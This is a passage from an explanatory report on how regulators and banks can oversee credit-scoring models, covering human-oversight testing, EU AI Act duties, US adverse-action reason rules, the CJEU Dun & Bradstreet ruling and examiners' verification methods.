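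The bank also has to consider what each error costs. In the earlier lending example, a default cost $8,000 and refusing a good borrower cost $600. If the overseer's 20 corrections all stop loans that would have defaulted and her 47 mistakes all turn away good borrowers, she saves the bank $160,000 and costs it about $28,000. The bank gains about $132,000 overall, even though she increases the number of errors. If she instead approves 20 good borrowers the model would have refused and 47 people who then default, the bank loses about $364,000 overall.

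### Testing oversight before deployment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight is effective, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers work with the system for a set time and measure whether they detect bad results and override them correctly.

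Checklists are quick, but they don't count errors, so they can't show whether oversight works. The overseer who adds 47 errors could pass every item. Experiments are expensive and need people who know how to run them, and their results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. For a bank that refuses thousands of loans a year, an experiment seems worthwhile even if the checklist raises no concerns.

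The bank could randomly assign officers to see either the score alone or the score with each feature's contribution. Both groups would judge the same past applications, some with planted faults. These should include different kinds of fault, such as a wrong record, a guarantor whom the model ignores, and a misleading pattern in the model itself, because showing the contributions may help with some kinds and not others. The bank would then compare how many wrong results each group corrected, how many correct ones it overturned, and how much the resulting decisions would cost.

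Small tests can mislead. If officers correct 40% of 50 planted faults, the true rate could be from about 26% to 54%. To distinguish reliably between rates of 40% and 50%, the bank needs almost 400 faulty cases for each display, for example 20 officers with 20 faults each. The bank also shouldn't put a fault in every second application to save time, because officers who expect so many errors will probably check more carefully than they normally do.

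A test also needs to include both correct and incorrect advice. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two kinds of AI help for people who report illegal online content. When the AI was right, people chose the correct legal provision about as often with a conventional explanation (86.7%) as with "evaluative" help (82.0%), and they were faster with the conventional explanation, so a test with only correct advice would have favoured it. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell much less with evaluative help, although this depended on the type of error.

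*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a study in which professional product inspectors used an AI system to look for defects. When the system also highlighted the suspicious area of the picture, inspectors found 93% of the defects instead of 82%, without working more slowly. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of faulty and sound products they judged correctly) rose from 88.6% to 96.3%. These figures imply that they wrongly rejected about 0.4% of sound products instead of 4.8%.

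That is a large improvement, but the highlights were explanations, not a readable model. An inspector can also check a highlighted spot by looking at the product, while a loan officer can't see whether someone will repay. None of these studies tested examiners from a public authority. A financial supervisor could do so by giving two teams the same set of past decisions with planted faults. One team would have the model's curves, and the other could only run the model on cases of its choice.

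## What authorities may demand, and what they can learn from it

European and American law let authorities demand a lot of information about a credit model, and both require lenders to explain refusals. Neither requires the model to be inherently interpretable. An interpretable model makes it much easier for authorities to check whether a stated reason is true. It helps them less in checking whether the model uses a forbidden factor, and they can't tell from the model alone whether it is the one the lender uses.

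### What developers must document

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could put people's rights at risk and, where relevant, how to read its logs. The provider must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and information that helps explain the output only "where applicable".

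This wording could allow black-box models. A provider could supply a risk score, SHAP values and error rates, and argue that a loan officer can interpret the result. The Act does not require an inherently interpretable model. Technical standards should eventually make "sufficiently transparent" more precise, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

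The provider must also write technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to include the system's general logic, the main design choices, the origin and cleaning of the training data, signed test reports, and later changes. It must also include any trade-offs the provider made in meeting the Act's requirements, so a provider that gave up some transparency for accuracy should have to record that. This resembles Rudin's weaker proposal, but Annex IV doesn't require the provider to have tried an interpretable method.

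High-risk systems must also be able to log events automatically (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions aren't enough when people work with the system, because many failures come from how they delegate to it or oversee it. In the bank's case, such a log would record the refusal, but not whether the officer had looked at the disputed bill before she accepted the result.

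### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers only the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, except critical infrastructure. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

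The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 of the AI Act may therefore have limited practical impact. Article 86 could still matter when a loan officer makes the final decision based on a score, since the GDPR right may not cover such decisions.

In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC calls for explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. A bank might give "your payment record and our risk model" as the main elements of a refusal, but the applicant still wouldn't know which bill to dispute.

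### When the duties start

An amending law postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring of individuals, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem.

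The new dates apply to the rules on documentation, logs, instructions and oversight, and to the definition of "high-risk". The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't postpone Article 86 or the inspection powers in Article 74, so these have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But both depend on the definition of "high-risk", so it's doubtful that anyone can use them against a credit model before December 2027.

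Under Article 111, a system already in service when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The article doesn't specify whether retraining on corrected data, as the bank did to produce version 8, is a significant change. A bank that wants to avoid the new duties has a reason to put its model into service before they start and leave the design unchanged.

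### What inspectors may see

For a bank's credit model, the inspecting authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the provider must give the supervisor full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the supervisor needs them for its work. Where appropriate, the provider can give this access remotely, for instance through a connection that lets the authority's software send requests to the provider's. Authorities can also remotely use their powers under the EU's general product-safety law to make unannounced inspections and to obtain product samples and reverse-engineer them.

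Access to source code requires a reasoned request and two further conditions:

1. The authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
2. It has exhausted the tests and checks that are possible with the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

An inspector therefore has to test the system first and read the code last, the order advocates of testing would probably choose.

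The source code may not reveal much. Two banks could use InterpretML's public code and get very different income curves, because the curves come from training and are stored separately from the code. A neural network's behaviour likewise depends on its trained weights. Article 74 doesn't specifically mention curves or weights. A provider can easily put an EBM's curves in the documentation, to which the authority has full access, but printing TabPFN-3's 53 million parameters there wouldn't help the authority.

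These requirements don't apply until December 2027, so no authority can yet have used source code to enforce them. Claims about how much inspectors will learn from this access therefore can't yet be based on experience.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets these duties in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, which must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason just because the applicant may not see how it relates to credit. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too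 short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

For a scorecard, the CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for that factor. One method uses the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

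The applicant in the loan table has 5 points for a late bill and 3 for a short credit history. The bank refuses at 8 points, so applicants with 7 points only just pass. Suppose 80% of applicants with 7 points also have a late bill.

| | Late bill | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 5 | 3 |
| Average for applicants who just passed | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 1.0 | **2.4** |
| Average for all applicants | 1.0 | 1.2 |
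| Difference | **4.0** | 1.8 |

The applicant's main problem is her short history if she is compared with people who just passed, but the late bill if she is compared with everybody. This bank would probably list both, but a lender with 30 factors and room for four reasons could leave some out depending on which average it uses. A readable scorecard therefore still leaves lenders the discretion that Bordt and colleagues criticise in explanations of black boxes.

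A black box has no points for each factor, so the lender has to calculate similar numbers, such as with SHAP. If a model only adds up points, SHAP with the just-passing applicants as its comparison group gives exactly the differences in the table, 1.0 and 2.4. With a black box, SHAP also divides the joint effects of several factors between them, and there are no true factor scores to check the result against. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but it's unclear how a lender could show this for a model without factor scores. Even with an EBM, the lender has to decide how much of a pair term to attribute to missed payments and how much to income.

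A lender could instead train a simple scorecard to imitate the black box and take the reasons from the scorecard, but the two may rely on different factors, as in Rudin's rearrest example.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the proper use of the bureau's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", as America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports. Lenders must still give accurate reasons because the Act and Regulation B require it.

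In the United States, Regulation B used to cover *disparate impact*, where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage. A new rule ended that coverage on 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). By then the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

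Before the change, a gap between the refusal rates of men and women could start a case whatever model the lender used. Now an examiner has more reason to look inside the model for a rule like the one in the credit-card table that adds two points for being female, and less reason to pursue the same disadvantage if it comes from features correlated with sex.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people in her position are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the automated decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

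The court judges an explanation by whether the person can understand it. The explanation must address the person's own case, including how different data could have affected the result. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

A bank therefore couldn't satisfy the court just by sending an applicant its EBM's curves. It would do better to tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had missed one payment instead of two. That is more than an American notice has to contain. A bank with a black-box model can calculate this too, by changing the number of missed payments and rerunning the model, so the ruling doesn't require or clearly favour interpretable models.

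### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors also want to know whether a bank understands the models it relies on. Their main guidance on this in the United States was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers both checks that advocates of interpretability and advocates of testing disagree about: whether a model is conceptually sound and how its predictions compare with outcomes.

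However, *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, says that the guidance isn't enforceable and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. KPMG's *Model risk management* notes that they can still criticise a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI, so it would cover a large bank's EBM but not a language model that drafts the bank's loan decisions. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

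In September 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how existing guidance is hard to apply to AI models that people can't easily explain. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* concludes from it that regulators may need to balance performance and explainability.

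That is closer to Ribeiro and colleagues' view than to Rudin's. Before accepting a model that is harder to explain, a supervisor could ask the bank to compare its accuracy with that of a more explainable model on the bank's own loans.

### What an inspector can establish

The kind of model a bank uses affects how an examiner can check whether the model uses applicants' sex, whether the bank gave an applicant a false reason for its decision, and whether the bank has shown her a different model from the one it uses.

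| Question | Additive model | Black box with explanations | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it use a banned factor? | Read the list of features and the factor's graphs | Read the list of features, then change the factor in real records and rerun them | Change names, pronouns and other clues in letters and rerun them |
| Is the stated reason the real one? | Look up the factor's contribution | Change the fact and see how the result moves | Change the fact in the text and rerun it several times |
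| Is it the model in use? | Recalculate past decisions independently | Rerun past decisions on a copy of the model | Rerun past decisions, if that version still exists |

The additive model makes it only slightly easier to detect direct use of a banned factor. A black box for tabular data also has a list of features, and it can't use sex directly if sex isn't on the list. If sex is on the list, the examiner can switch it in 10,000 past applications and count how many results change. This is safer than relying on the bank's SHAP values, which a dishonest developer can manipulate. An EBM's graphs also show the size of the effect for every kind of applicant, including kinds missing from the records. With either model, the examiner has to compare results between groups to find features that stand in for sex.

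A language model has no list of features, so the examiner has to think of each clue in a letter that could reveal an applicant's sex, such as a name, a pronoun or a mention of maternity leave. If she changes such clues in 3,000 letters and no decision changes, she can be 95% confident that these changes would alter the decision for fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar letters. The result doesn't cover clues she didn't think of. With Steerling, she could see whether a demographic concept contributed to the wording, but the model's 32 unread layers may have used the information earlier.

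An additive model helps most with checking stated reasons. Suppose the bank told the applicant in March that it refused her because of her low income. In version 7, her income contributed −0.4, which made her look safer than the average applicant. Even if the examiner attributes the whole +0.3 pair term to income, income's total contribution is still −0.1, so the stated reason was false.

With a black box, the examiner could raise the income on the application and run it again. If the result is still a refusal, the stated reason looks doubtful. If it changes to an approval, income mattered but may not have been the main reason, because removing a missed payment might also have reversed the decision.

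A language model can generate a reason for its decision, but that reason may not describe how the model reached it. The examiner could test the reason by removing the late bill from the application and repeating the request several times, since the model's answers may vary.

If an officer made the final decision, the examiner also needs the officer's reasons. Under the CFPB's rules, the stated reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If she passed the scoring and the officer then refused her, the reasons must come from the officer's review, not from the model's contributions.

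To check which model the bank uses, the examiner should pick past decisions at random and replay them. If the bank secretly used another model that gives different results in 2% of cases, a sample of 150 would include at least one mismatch about 95% of the time. She should also compare some log entries with the letters that applicants received, in case the bank has altered the log.

She can do the replay for an EBM on her own computer. If she has only a remote connection to a black box, she sees the answers of whatever model the bank has connected, so she should also ask for a copy of the model and compare its digital fingerprint with one the bank filed earlier.

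A copy of a bank's finished model doesn't show how the bank made it. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) propose saving *provenance records*, which document the data, every cleaning step and the resulting model. They tested this on a linear regression with one input and used the records to reproduce its formula in Excel. For a black box, they saved examples of changes that would reverse its predictions, because a person can't work through the model's calculation.

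A formula with one input is about the easiest possible case, so we can't infer much from the experiment about a bank's model with dozens of features. But an examiner could learn from provenance records that somebody deleted a group of borrowers before training, which she couldn't see from the curves or by running the model.

### Gaming, trade secrets and missing skills

Lenders worry that applicants will game a model if they know how it works. Whether disclosure does harm depends on which factor applicants change. If they respond to the loan table by paying their bills on time, the bank gets better borrowers, but if they only manipulate their debt ratio, as in Lipton's example, the score becomes less accurate.

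The risk that applicants will game a model depends partly on who sees it. Article 74 makes the information inspectors obtain confidential, so their access shouldn't help applicants game the model. Explanations to applicants carry more risk because people can compare them. A few dozen refused applicants could probably work out most of a five-line table this way, but a large black box would be much harder to reconstruct.

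Keeping the model secret also prevents people from knowing which errors in their records matter, as happened to Rodríguez with COMPAS. A better protection is to choose factors that are hard to fake and keep checking whether each one still predicts default, both of which are easier with a readable model.

In one respect, trade secrets are a more serious problem for readable models than for black boxes. A competitor who sees a points table can copy it in a minute, but an authority can test a black box remotely without receiving a copy.

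Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses the claim, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). The ruling also held that an Austrian rule was incompatible with EU law because it generally denied people access whenever that would endanger a trade secret. Submitting the information this way protects companies from competitors, but an applicant who doesn't see it has to trust that the court or authority has understood it.

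*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise and money that effective oversight needs. A credit scorecard requires far less expertise to oversee than the AI agents discussed in that paper, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. But *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) also finds that EU countries are unevenly prepared to check high-risk systems in general.

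Buscemi and colleagues try to make the work easier by breaking the Act's requirements into specific checks. The checks include *controls*, such as confirming that the system keeps a log that nobody can secretly alter, and *tests*, such as measuring whether the predicted risks match what happened. Assessors can apply them to any kind of model.

A readable model makes it easier for an examiner to replay a decision or check the reason given for it, but she still needs statistical skills to draw a proper sample or compare error rates between groups. The AI Act has financial supervisors inspect banks' systems, which should help because many of them already examine the models banks use to measure risk.
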